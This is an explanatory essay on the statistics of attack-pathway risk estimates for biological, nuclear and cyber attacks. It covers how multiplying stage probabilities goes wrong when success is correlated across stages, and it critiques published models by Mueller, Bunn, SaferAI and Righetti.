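# Correlated Stage Success and Actor Selection in Estimates of Attack Pathways

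## Stages, actors and the rule for multiplying probabilities

An attack pathway estimate is an estimate of how likely someone is to build and use a weapon capable of mass casualties. An analyst splits the attempt into stages, such as planning, getting materials, production and delivery, gives each stage a probability of success, and multiplies the probabilities. The sequence of stages is the attack pathway, and the person or group that attempts it, or might attempt it, is the actor. Many recent estimates are about biological weapons and how much an AI system could help, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that must succeed at several stages in a row.

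Multiplying success rates across stages causes problems because people who get through the early stages tend to be more skilled, better funded or more persistent than the people who set out. A success rate averaged over everyone who might try is therefore usually too low for the few who reach the later stages. The probability theory is elementary, but analysts handle the problem in quite different ways.

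### What goes into an estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management. It calculates risk as the product of three terms: how often somebody starts the sequence of events, the probability that the sequence runs to its end, and the harm that follows if it does. The second term covers all the stages. For deliberate attacks, the paper splits the first term into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes in a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three terms to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies have published.

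*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, also estimates risk, using a six-parameter model that turns the results of AI capability tests into a yearly figure. Such estimates are useful to AI companies because several have promised extra safeguards once a model crosses some threshold of danger, and a test score alone does not show how dangerous a model is.

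Analysts can't estimate the middle term by counting past cases, at least for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. Analysts of computer crime can check their estimates against breach reports and databases of known vulnerabilities, but those who study biological attacks have to combine estimates for each stage. Murray and colleagues give further reasons for splitting a pathway into stages. Experts can answer narrow questions more easily than a broad one that requires them to hold many factors in mind at once. Splitting also shows which stage holds most actors back, which helps in deciding where to put a safeguard. Benchmarks for AI systems mostly cover narrow skills, so analysts can match them to a stage much more easily than to a whole attack.

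### Why studies of AI help measure stages separately

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success due to AI help. It can be a ratio (the chance doubles) or a difference in percentage points (the chance goes from 10% to 20%). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how loosely the term is used. Researchers at RAND count any gain in human performance, the UK AI Safety Institute uses the term for harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model. The same paper describes the randomised controlled trial, the main method for measuring uplift in people. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI and compare how the two groups do.

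No one can run such a trial on a complete attack pathway. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks from 527 non-experts. They write that researchers "cannot and must not" let anyone carry out such plans outside a controlled sandbox. Instead, experts read the plans, scored the likelihood of success for each element and gave separate scores for the entire chain. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an end-to-end test by AI companies would also be highly unethical, so their evidence has to come from knowledge tests, planning exercises and subtasks.

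Researchers also design the tasks themselves with caution. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a study in which 50 biology experts and 50 students did written research tasks, one for each of five stages. Each task concerned a different process and a different agent, so the combined answers would not give a participant the method for any one weapon. Separate tasks also let graders score each answer against a fixed rubric, which is hard to do with an open-ended exercise, and the results showed at which stages the model helped. Every participant did all five tasks in random order, so someone who did badly on an early stage still attempted the later ones, which would not happen in a real attack.

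There is also a statistical reason, which is that few people finish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. Only nine completed the core sequence of three tasks, four with AI and five without, which is far too few to estimate an effect precisely. More than half of each group passed one particular task of the three, so the comparison on that task has more data. Even this trial left out some real-world steps, and its participants did not join the tasks into one end-to-end project.

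Some researchers would measure stages separately even if they could measure the whole pathway. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies should record success at several key points along a modular protocol, because a single yes-or-no result on uplift shows little about how AI changes what people do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. Analysts using this literature will therefore mostly find figures for single stages, which they will have to combine.

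### The chain rule

People use "the probability of success" to mean three different quantities, and most confusion in this area comes from substituting one for another. Suppose a pathway has three stages, A, B and C.

The *average stage probability*, which statisticians call a marginal probability, is the share of all actors in a population who would pass a stage. For stage B, this counts every actor, including those who would have failed at stage A and never reached B. A study that gives every task to every participant, as OpenAI's did, measures something like this probability.

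The *conditional stage probability* is the chance of passing a stage among actors who passed every earlier one. For stage B, it excludes actors who failed at stage A.

The *pathway probability* is the chance that one actor, picked at random from the population, passes all the stages. Statisticians call it a joint probability.

The chain rule connects the last two:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

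The rule follows from the definition of "given". P(B given A) is the share of actors who pass both A and B, divided by the share who pass A. Multiplying it by P(A) therefore gives the share who pass both, and multiplying that by P(C given A and B) gives the share who pass all three. The derivation assumes nothing about weapons or people, so the rule holds however the stages depend on one another. Anterola and colleagues say the product in their own model is exact because each term presupposes success at all earlier stages.

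The independence assumption is something extra. It treats success at one stage as carrying no information about success at another, so that P(B given A) is simply P(B), and P(C given A and B) is simply P(C). The rule then shortens to

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C)

This shorter formula rests on an empirical assumption about a population of actors, which may be true, false or close enough. Because the two formulas look so alike, an analyst can write down the first, fill it with figures from tests of all comers, and end up using the second by mistake. The cyberattack model in Anterola and colleagues' paper illustrates how close the two are. Its stage probabilities are conditional by definition, yet the paper lists the neglect of correlation across stages among its simplifications.

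Independence usually fails because of a shared factor, meaning a trait such as skill, money or persistence that affects success at several stages. Murray and colleagues give the attacker's skill level as their example of a common cause.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical population of 10,000 actors facing three stages, one in ten is strong and passes each stage with probability 0.8. The rest are weak and pass each stage with probability 0.1. Within each type the stages are independent, so a strong actor who has passed the first stage still has a 0.8 chance of passing the second.

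The average probability of success at each of the three stages is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. If the stages were independent, the pathway probability would be 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0049, or about 0.5%, and about 49 of the 10,000 would succeed.

The true figure is much higher. A strong actor passes all three stages with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and a weak one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Weighting these by each group's share of actors gives 0.1 × 0.512 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0521, or 5.2%, which is 521 actors. The dependence factor is the true pathway probability divided by the product of the averages, and here it is 10.6.

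Following the actors through the stages shows where the difference comes from. The counts below are the expected ones.

| Point in the pathway | Strong actors left | Weak actors left | Total left | Strong share | Chance of passing the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 17% |
| After stage 1 | 800 | 900 | 1,700 | 47% | 43% |
| After stage 2 | 640 | 90 | 730 | 88% | 71% |
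| After stage 3 | 512 | 9 | 521 | 98% | – |

The last column gives the conditional stage probabilities. Their product, 0.17 × 0.429 × 0.714 = 0.0521, is the right answer. An analyst who knew those three numbers could calculate it without knowing that there are strong and weak actors.

The average is accurate at the first stage, where nobody has dropped out yet. It is too low by a factor of 2.5 at the second stage and 4.2 at the third, and these two errors multiply to 10.6. Adding stages increases the error, and with five stages of the same kind the dependence factor would be about 230.

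The 5.2% is an average and does not match any actor's chance of success in the example. A strong actor has about an even chance of finishing, and a weak one has a chance of one in a thousand. Weak actors make up nine tenths of those who start but account for only nine of the 521 successes.

The size of the factor depends on how much the two types of actor differ. If every actor passed each stage with probability 0.17, the factor would be exactly 1. If strong actors passed with probability 0.4 and weak ones with probability 0.144, the average at each stage would still be 17%, but the factor would be only about 1.9. The three stage averages alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, although the true probability of passing all three stages differs among them by a factor of more than ten.

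### Correlation and selection

There are two ways to describe what happened in the example, and people who use one do not always recognise the other.

One description is correlation between success at the first stage and success at the second. If the two were unrelated, 2.9% of all 10,000 actors would pass both stages. In fact 7.3% would, and the correlation coefficient is 0.31. The other description is selection, in which weaker actors drop out and the mix changes, though no individual improves. After the first stage, the share of strong actors has risen from 10% to 47%, and a group with that mix passes the second stage 43% of the time.

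A little algebra shows that these are the same fact. Let each actor have a personal chance *p* of passing any given stage, and let *p* vary across the population with mean *m* and variance *v*. The share of actors who pass two stages is the average of *p*², which equals *m*² + *v*. Independence would give *m*², so the excess, *v*, is the covariance between the two successes. Dividing by the share who pass the first stage gives the conditional probability of passing the second:

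P(B given A) = *m* + *v*/*m*

In the example, *m* is 0.17 and *v* is 0.0441, which gives 0.17 + 0.26 = 0.43, the figure in the table. The variance in ability causes both the correlation between stages and the selection effect, so neither occurs if *v* is zero.

If weaker actors drop out early, and whatever made them weak at the first stage still matters later, then success at one stage is correlated with success at the next. Assuming independence means assuming that the actors who pass the early stages are no better at the later ones than the group that started.

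The example leaves out two effects that may occur in real populations. First, strength at one stage could go with weakness at another, as with a gifted technician who is poor at organising. If this pattern were strong enough, it would push the dependence factor below 1. Second, an actor may learn something or become better equipped by passing a stage, which raises the later conditional probabilities without changing which actors remain.

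Analysts deal with this in four main ways. Some multiply the average stage probabilities anyway, and either accept the error or argue that it is small. Some ask experts to judge each stage for an actor who has already passed the earlier ones, which gives the conditional probabilities that the chain rule requires. Others model the differences between actors directly, calculate the pathway probability for each kind of actor, and only then average. Others estimate the probability of the pathway as a whole instead of combining estimates for each stage.

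## The case for multiplying average stage probabilities

The simplest of the four approaches is to estimate the average stage probability for each stage and multiply these averages together. Its main advantage is that the inputs can come from separate studies. Researchers who want averages for an early stage and a late one can recruit two groups, give each group one task and count who succeeds. To estimate the conditional stage probability of the late stage, they need people who have reached that stage, and the trial by Hong and colleagues showed that such people are scarce.

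Anyone can also check the calculation, and analysts who disagree about the result can compare their inputs one by one to find where they differ. While developing SaferAI's methodology, Murray and colleagues ran a test on a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing twelve of their probabilities. They falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. One reviewer is a small sample, but the expert could hardly have found three separate errors in a single overall estimate.

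Defenders of multiplication can accept that stage successes are correlated and still argue that ignoring the correlation does little harm. An analyst can deliberately set the input probabilities high, which may offset the neglected correlation. The correlation may also matter less than the uncertainty about how many people would attempt an attack. These arguments can be tested against two well-known estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism.

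### Mueller's twenty hurdles

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008) that a terrorist group would have to clear about twenty hurdles to build and set off a nuclear weapon. With a one-in-two chance at each hurdle, the odds of clearing all twenty are 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. With a one-in-three chance, they are about one in 3.5 billion. Mueller argued that even a one-in-two chance was generous because a group would probably do worse at most hurdles, so the real odds should be longer than one in a million.

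A chapter on nuclear alarmism from the Cato Institute makes the same case without multiplying probabilities. The group must recruit people with rare skills and total loyalty. Any of its many accomplices could betray it, the work must stay secret for months or years, and the weapon may be a dud.

According to the chapter, a group has to clear the hurdles "in sequence", and the discussion of each later hurdle is about a group that has cleared the earlier ones, so the steps are conditional in form. If the even chance at hurdle fifteen is the chance for a group that has already cleared fourteen, the chain rule applies and the multiplication is exact. The inputs are then the weak point. The chapter's reasons for pessimism repeatedly involve a few traits, mainly technical skill, loyalty and secrecy. A group that has kept a conspiracy together through fourteen hurdles has shown these traits, and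 an even chance at the fifteenth may no longer be generous. If the chance were one in two at each of the first five hurdles and nine in ten at each of the other fifteen, the group would succeed about once in 155 attempts.

The number of stages determines whether generous inputs can offset neglected dependence. In the earlier population of strong and weak actors, the average chance of success is 17% at every stage. Suppose an analyst uses 50% to be safe. For three stages, the analyst gets 12.5%, well above the true 5.2%. For five stages, the result is 3.1% against a true 3.3%, so the two errors nearly cancel. For twenty stages, it is one in a million against a true figure of about one in 870, too low by a factor of 1,200. After the first few stages, nearly all the remaining actors are strong, and each further stage stops only a fifth of them, while the analyst's estimate halves each time.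 For a long pathway, an input has to be generous even for the strongest actors, whereas Mueller's defence is about what a typical group could manage.

### Bunn's three steps

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, also multiplied and reached a far higher figure. In the numerical example that Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, works through, there are two capable groups, each with a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or the material for one. The attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, an average over four means of acquisition. The group then has a 0.4 chance of ending up with a working weapon, and after that a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it. The product is 0.056 per attempt. With 0.6 attempts expected per year, the risk of an attack is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years. (One term in the printed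 sum is 0.5 where the list of inputs has 0.05, but only 0.05 gives the published result.)

Bunn's later steps are explicitly conditional. The 0.4 applies to a group that has acquired the material, and the 0.7 to a group that has a usable weapon. The equations also let success probabilities differ between groups and between attempts, although for simplicity the example uses the same numbers for both groups.

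This simplification matters if a reader treats the inputs as averages over all groups. Suppose one group has chances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at the three steps and the other has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, but the mean chance of success per attempt rises from 5.6% to 8.6%, and the ten-year risk rises from 29% to 43%.

Bunn's figure per attempt is nearly 60,000 times Mueller's because Bunn multiplies three probabilities and Mueller multiplies twenty. Bunn's probabilities are lower on average, with a geometric mean of 0.38 compared with Mueller's 0.5 for each step. To get 5.6% from twenty steps, an analyst would have to assign each one a probability of 87%, which is part of the reason some critics distrust long lists of stages.

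Bunn's article also shows that readers can find errors in a calculation when all its inputs are given. In one of its policy examples, counterterrorism removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%, and the ten-year risk falls from 29% to 9.4%. But the calculation mistakenly applies the 40% cut to the yearly risk, 0.034, instead of the chance of success per attempt, 0.056. With the correct number, the ten-year risk falls only to about 15%.

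### Uncertainty about intent

Bunn counted three to six known attempts at acquisition over fifteen years, or 0.2 to 0.4 a year. If many others went undetected, two groups together might be making as many as 0.8 attempts a year. At 5.6% per attempt, a rate of 0.2 to 0.8 attempts a year gives a ten-year risk of 11% to 37%. The Cato Institute chapter implies an even lower rate of attempts. It calls the evidence of al Qaeda's interest in nuclear weapons limited and often ambiguous, and cites a recovered computer showing that the group had earmarked only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction.

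The argument has some force for a short pathway, because uncertainty about the number of attempts changes Bunn's answer more than the difference between a strong group and a weak one did above. The argument is much weaker for a pathway of twenty stages, where ignoring dependence between stages can change the answer by a factor of a thousand or more.

Uncertainty about intent also differs from neglected dependence. The analyst's best guess at the number of attempts may be too high or too low, whereas ignoring a shared factor that helps at every stage always makes the product too low. An analyst can correct that second error without knowing more about intent.

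Intent and ability are probably related as well. Bunn expects many groups to be opportunistic and to try when they think their chances are good. If so, the groups that try are already more able than those that only might try. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their method, which does not measure how the number of actors varies with the probability of success.

### The 2025 cyber risk models

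*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses multiplication in a more elaborate way. It applies SaferAI's methodology to nine types of cyberattack, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. Each model includes the tactics the attack requires, and each tactic either succeeds or fails.

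Nine human experts supplied the estimates for one of the models, a ransomware attack on a small company. They considered each of its ten inputs at five levels of AI capability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI could solve. For each of the 50 combinations, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed the results in a workshop and estimated all 50 again. For the other eight models, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts.

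The researchers asked for the probability of success at each tactic given success at the previous one, so these models do not simply multiply averages. Murray and colleagues argue that asking about the previous tactic is equivalent to asking about all the earlier ones, because failure at any tactic means the whole attack fails. This is true if an attacker who fails drops out at once, since anyone who passes the fourth tactic must then have passed the first three. But it does not follow merely from every tactic being necessary. The tactics may occur in a different order in the attack than in the model, and one tactic may recur, so an expert could easily picture an attacker who has passed the previous tactic but not all the earlier ones.

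Conditioning only on the previous stage produces a moderate error. If all the strong and weak actors in the earlier example attempt all three stages, this method gives a pathway probability of 3.1%. The true value is 5.2%, and the independence assumption gives 0.5%.

The researchers combine the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which means repeatedly drawing random values for the inputs and calculating the result. Each time, they pick one expert at random and draw all the values from that expert's ranges. This keeps a pessimistic expert's high numbers together. If one expert puts each of three stages at 10% and another puts each at 30%, averaging each stage and then multiplying gives 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. Taking one expert at a time gives 0.1% or 2.7%, with a mean of 1.4%.

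The algebra is the same as for strong and weak actors, but the correlation here is in the experts' uncertainty. Both experts may think that all attackers are alike and disagree only about how skilled those attackers are. Better evidence could settle which expert is right, but real differences between attackers would remain even if every expert agreed. Sampling one expert at a time therefore does not represent an attacker whose skill helps at several stages.

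Murray and colleagues discuss that kind of dependence in the methodology paper. An analyst could model the attacker's skill as a common parent, a variable that feeds into several stages. If the cause is unknown, the analyst could use a copula, a function that links several probabilities while leaving each one unchanged. They say they left both out of the cyber models for simplicity. Later in the paper, they say that common parents handle shared causes such as skill, but this seems to describe what the method allows more than what the cyber models contain.

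The cyber models capture some dependence in other ways. Each model fixes the class of attacker, on a five-level scale from hobbyists to the most capable states, so its attackers vary less than everyone who might try. The AI's benchmark score feeds into many of the stages, so a better AI raises their success probabilities together. But groups within a class still differ, and Murray and colleagues note that treating a stage as simply pass or fail loses information. For example, an attacker may get in but leave traces that make them easier to catch later.

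Their models also treat alternative techniques as independent when an attacker can try several and needs only one to work. Ignoring a shared factor then makes the estimate too high. For two alternatives at 17% each, assuming independence gives a 31% chance that at least one succeeds. With the strong and weak actors, the chance is 27%, because weak actors tend to fail at both. In a model with both necessary stages and alternatives, this overestimate partly offsets the underestimate for the necessary stages.

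The nine experts in the study disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities of success. This fits the argument that doubt about intent dominates, though the researchers point out that probabilities have less room to vary because they cannot exceed 1. Across the nine models, the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage contributed similarly to the uncertainty in total risk.

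### When multiplication is exact

The earlier algebra extends to stages at which the same actor has different chances, *p* at one and *q* at another. If luck at one stage has no bearing on luck at the other, the share of the population that passes both is

average of *p* × average of *q* + covariance of *p* and *q*

Multiplying the averages is exact when the covariance is zero, as it is if all actors are alike. With two stages, the covariance is also zero if either *p* or *q* is the same for every actor, however much the other varies.

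The covariance is also zero if success depends on luck rather than on who is trying, provided that luck is independent from stage to stage. A period of lax policing that helps an actor at several stages correlates success across those stages, just as differences in skill would, even if all actors are identical.

The remaining case is a pathway whose stages need unrelated traits. If one stage takes money and another takes patience, and rich actors are no more patient than poor ones, then actors who pass the first stage are no more likely than others to pass the second. Money is an imperfect example in practice, because an actor who has it can often hire people with the traits it lacks.

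### Limits that hold under any dependence

An analyst who knows only the average stage probabilities can still put limits on the pathway probability. It is at most the smallest of the averages, because everyone who passes all the stages passes the hardest one. With *n* stages, it is at least the sum of the averages minus (*n* − 1), or zero if that is negative, because the share of actors who fail at least one stage cannot exceed the sum of the shares who fail each stage.

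For three stages at 17%, the sum is 0.51, and subtracting 2 gives a negative number, so the pathway probability can be anywhere from 0 to 17%. It is 17% if the same 17% of actors pass every stage, and 0 if, say, a different 17% pass each stage. Assuming independence gives 0.5%, so the dependence factor could be anything from 0 to about 35. Dependence hardly matters when every stage is easy, because the range is much narrower. Three stages at 95% give a pathway probability between 85% and 95%, and multiplying gives 86%.

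If the inputs are averages over all groups, the limits also show that the two nuclear estimates depend on the independence assumption to different degrees. Bunn's three steps give a range of 0 to 20% per attempt, so the true figure can be at most 3.6 times the published 5.6%. Mueller's twenty steps, each with a 50% chance, give a range of 0 to 50%, and the independence assumption accounts for almost all of the drop from one in two to one in a million.

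If the only link between stages is a single shared factor that never lowers the chance of success at any of them, the lower limit rises to the product of the averages. For three stages that each average 17%, the range is then 0.5% to 17%. Multiplying therefore gives a lower limit, which helps someone arguing that a risk is at least a certain size but doesn't support Mueller's argument that a risk is very small.

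## Judging each stage given success at the earlier ones

An analyst can multiply stage probabilities without assuming the stages are independent by asking experts for the probability of each stage given success at the earlier ones, instead of an average probability. This method is limited by the experts' knowledge, because hardly anyone has seen people reach the late stages of an attack pathway.

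Righetti takes this approach for one pair of stages in a model of bioterrorism and explains the adjustment in enough detail for a reader to check it.

### The six parameters

The model covers individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. It multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with enough education and money to try
- the share of them who could succeed at the laboratory stage
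- the share of those who could also overcome operational obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding the police
- the share who would make an attempt in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths in such an epidemic

The first five give the yearly chance of an epidemic, and the sixth turns that into expected deaths.

Righetti puts the chance of an epidemic from such an attack at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. It would rise to about 1.0% a year, with a range of 0.15% to 13%, if AI systems crossed two thresholds and nobody added new safeguards. AI would cross one threshold if, in a randomised trial, it enabled an extra 10 percentage points of STEM graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) to complete the laboratory stage. It would cross the other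 if, in a trial, it helped such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rated as satisfactory. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6% a year.

### Raising 20% to 50%

To estimate operational success, Righetti collected several rough comparisons. A method for predicting human error uses a failure rate of about 30% for novel, complex tasks, so the chance of overcoming four such obstacles in a row would be 0.7⁴, or 24%. In a database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents succeeded (21%). Success rates in other comparisons ranged from 2 of 32 for assassination plots against US presidents to 18 of 23 for sophisticated heists. Righetti concluded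 that about 20% of novices in general would succeed, with a range of 10% to 60%.

Several reviewers of an earlier draft pointed out that laboratory and operational success may be strongly correlated. People who pass the laboratory stage may be unusually capable or unusually willing to put in effort, and both traits would help them at the operational stage. Righetti agreed that the model needs the probability of operational success given laboratory success, and used judgement to raise the figure for novices from 20% to 50%. Righetti cites a published procedure for adding a correlation parameter but did not use it, to keep the model transparent and easy to amend.

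Going from 20% to 50% means a dependence factor of 2.5 for the two stages, but the correlation coefficient is small. Righetti estimates that about 1% of STEM graduates could pass the laboratory stage. If 20% of all graduates could pass the operational stage, and 50% of that 1% could, the correlation coefficient between the two successes is 0.075. Even if everyone who passed the laboratory stage also passed the operational one, it would be only 0.2. When only 1% of people can pass a stage, a weak correlation across the whole population can accompany a large difference among those who pass. The other 99% would still have an average operational success rate of 19.7%, so a study of graduates in general would provide almost no information about the difference.

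The starting figure of 20% is also an imperfect measure of the average stage probability. The 48 people in the weapons database had all chosen to make an attempt, and some may have failed for technical reasons. Lone attackers may also be worse at operations than other people, since research Righetti cites finds that many are incompetent and prone to mistakes. The 24% figure assumes that the four obstacles are independent, which repeats the original error within a single stage. The increase to 50% therefore has to correct for several mismatches, although Righetti justifies it by only one.

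### The figures in the tables

The 50% does not appear in Righetti's tables. The detailed tables give 26% for the same group, with a range of 10% to 70%, and the table in the executive summary gives 33%. The accompanying counts fall from 250,000 STEM graduates who could pass the laboratory stage to 100,000 who could pass both stages, which implies 40%. The row label in the summary tables describes these percentages as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the model uses them as success rates.

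The appendix on operational success gives no final number and does not show which figure is right. Righetti writes there that the estimate is "already conditioned on laboratory success" and that the aim was to avoid the "multiple-stage-fallacy", the mistake of reaching a very low probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages.

Part of the discrepancy may come from mixing two kinds of average. The geometric midpoint of 10% and 70% is 26%. Righetti often uses lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail, and a lognormal distribution with that range has a mean of about 32%. So 26% and 33% could be the median and mean of the same distribution, though that wouldn't explain the 50%.

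The choice matters more for the AI scenario than for the present. Multiplying the central values in the detailed tables, including the 26%, gives a yearly risk of 0.16% today and 1.14% with AI, close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%. Using 50% for everyone without a doctorate in laboratory biology gives 0.20% and 1.96%. The AI figure rises by almost three quarters, while today's rises by only about a quarter because most of the present risk in the model comes from people with doctorates. The headline estimate of about 1.0% therefore seems to include a much smaller adjustment than the one Righetti argues for in the text.

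### Skill, luck and persistence

Righetti notes that if laboratory success is mostly luck, the adjustment should be close to zero. The interviews for the report support both luck and talent as explanations. One scientist described a critical part of the work as highly variable, with some doctoral students succeeding on the first try. Others emphasised large differences in talent.

The effect can remain even if each attempt succeeds by luck alone, as long as people can try again. Suppose every attempt has a 10% chance of success, whoever makes it. Half the actors give up after one attempt, and the other half make up to ten. Those who try once succeed 10% of the time and the persistent actors 65% of the time, so 87% of those who pass are persistent. Righetti assumes that effort improves the odds at both stages. If that is right, people who pass the laboratory stage will do better than average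 at the operational stage, even if everyone is equally skilled.

The same problem arises within a stage that has many steps. As a rough check on laboratory success, Righetti assumes 14 difficult steps, each with a 3% error rate taken from studies of surgery, which gives a 0.97¹⁴, or 65%, chance of completing them all. Righetti adds that this estimate is biased low, because a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably better than average and so more likely than average to succeed at the eleventh.

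For surgeons, the bias is probably small. If half of them made errors 1% of the time and half made them 5% of the time, the answer would be 68% instead of 65%. The bias can be much larger for people who fail more often. Righetti's corresponding check for novices uses an 8% error rate at each of 100 actions, which gives a 0.02% chance of getting through them all. If half the novices had an error rate of 4% and half had 12%, the chance would be 0.84%, about 35 times higher. Righetti calls the novice figure highly uncertain, and the model uses 1% for STEM graduates.

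### Asking experts for the right quantity

Some of Righetti's evidence comes from a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters, described in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). For the laboratory stage, respondents estimated the chance of success after a given length of effort, so their answers are conditional on persistence. For the operational stage, they estimated how likely STEM graduates were to manage one particular step. The median expert said 10%, but a large cluster of experts gave much higher figures.

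That second question was about any STEM graduate, including those who could not have passed the laboratory stage. The answers therefore estimated an average probability of success, but the model requires the probability for people who have passed that stage. Righetti recognised this and treated the answers as a lower bound. The later review of the model may have the same problem. For the group with the least training, the median expert gave an operational success rate of 5.5% to 40%, compared with Righetti's 10% to 70%. The reviewers had read an earlier draft, and the published ranges do not show whether they were considering everyone in the group or only those who had passed the laboratory stage.

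The right question is "Of the STEM graduates who could complete the laboratory stage, what share could also complete the operational stage?" It is harder to answer than to write. An expert may still imagine a typical graduate and give the average for all graduates, or may imagine an ideal adversary, who is more capable than most of the graduates who would pass the laboratory stage.

An analyst can catch some bad answers by also asking for the average at each stage. Because of the upper limit on the pathway probability described earlier, the conditional probability can be at most the second stage's average divided by the first's. If 60% of people would pass the first stage and 20% would pass the second, any answer above 33% must be wrong. But if only 1% would pass the first stage, as in Righetti's model, and 20% would still pass the second, any answer from 0 to 100% is possible. The check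 therefore doesn't help with very selective stages, where conditioning can matter most.

### A rule from nuclear safety

Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983), which sets out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), gives a formula for turning an unconditional probability into a conditional one. Guttmann and Swain were mainly concerned with failure. If several people could each catch a fault, an accident requires all of them to miss it, and multiplying their separate error rates can make that look almost impossible.

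The rule moves the probability part of the way towards certainty:

P(B given A) = *p* + *d*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability for the second task considered alone, and *d* is the degree of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five of the handbook's equations for failure after failure have this form. A 1980 draft of the handbook in the archive of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also has equations for success after success, which divide the scale equivalently, so an analyst can apply the rule to an attack pathway. The results below are for a second stage with a 20% chance of success.

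| Level of dependence | *d* | Chance of passing the second stage | Dependence factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Low | 1/20 | 24% | 1.2 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 31% | 1.6 |
| High | 1/2 | 60% | 3.0 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5.0 |

Righetti's 50% corresponds to a *d* of 0.375, between moderate and high.

An example in the NRC draft shows how much difference the rule can make. Three tasks have error rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5%. If they were independent, the chance of failing all three would be 1.5 in 100 million, which the draft calls "unbelievably low" for most human activities. With low dependence between the first two tasks and high dependence between the last two, the chance is 2.7 in 100,000, about 1,800 times as high.

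The values of *d* came from judgement. According to the NRC draft, an earlier version of the method set low, moderate and high dependence at about a quarter, a half and three quarters. The two researchers dropped those values because even low dependence raised the chance of joint failure too much. They also rejected a logarithmic scale because it gave joint failure rates that seemed too small. They chose the final values because they gave believable answers for nuclear plants, and described them as interim. For the 20% stage above, the quarter, half and three-quarter values would give 40%, 60% and 80%, so an analyst who chose "low dependence" would get 40% instead of 24%.

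Yang and Park report that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades, although the handbook itself recommended revising the values as data became available. They tried to estimate *d* from the errors of student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. Their estimates ranged from about 20% to 100% across the eight pairs of actions they list, and each depends on only one or two cases in which a participant failed both actions. Yang and Park also assumed that the second action had an error rate of 0.1% on its own, because the observed rates might already include the effects of earlier mistakes. For one pair, using the observed rate of 33% instead would reduce *d* from 53% to about 30%. There are too few data to justify a particular value even for reactor operators, and the values for attackers could be quite different.

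The formula can also give impossible values when *p* is an average stage probability. If 60% of actors pass the first stage and 20% pass the second, high dependence gives a conditional probability of 60% for the second stage, but the true value can be at most 33% (20/60). This cannot happen if the first stage is at least as hard as the second, as it is in Righetti's model.

The THERP calculation conditions only on the task immediately before, so it also misses selection that builds up over several stages. In the earlier example of strong and weak actors, a *d* of 0.31 gives the correct 43% for the second stage, but the third stage needs a *d* of 0.66 to reach the correct 71%. Using 0.31 again would give the same underestimate as conditioning only on the previous stage.

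A newer method from the NRC uses no fixed scale. The analyst identifies how an earlier failure changes the circumstances of a later action, determines which influences on performance this affects, and recalculates the later probability. An analyst of attack pathways could similarly record what an actor would have learned or acquired by passing a stage. That would cover changes in the actor's situation, but the analyst would need a separate step to account for selection.

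### Whether to make the adjustment

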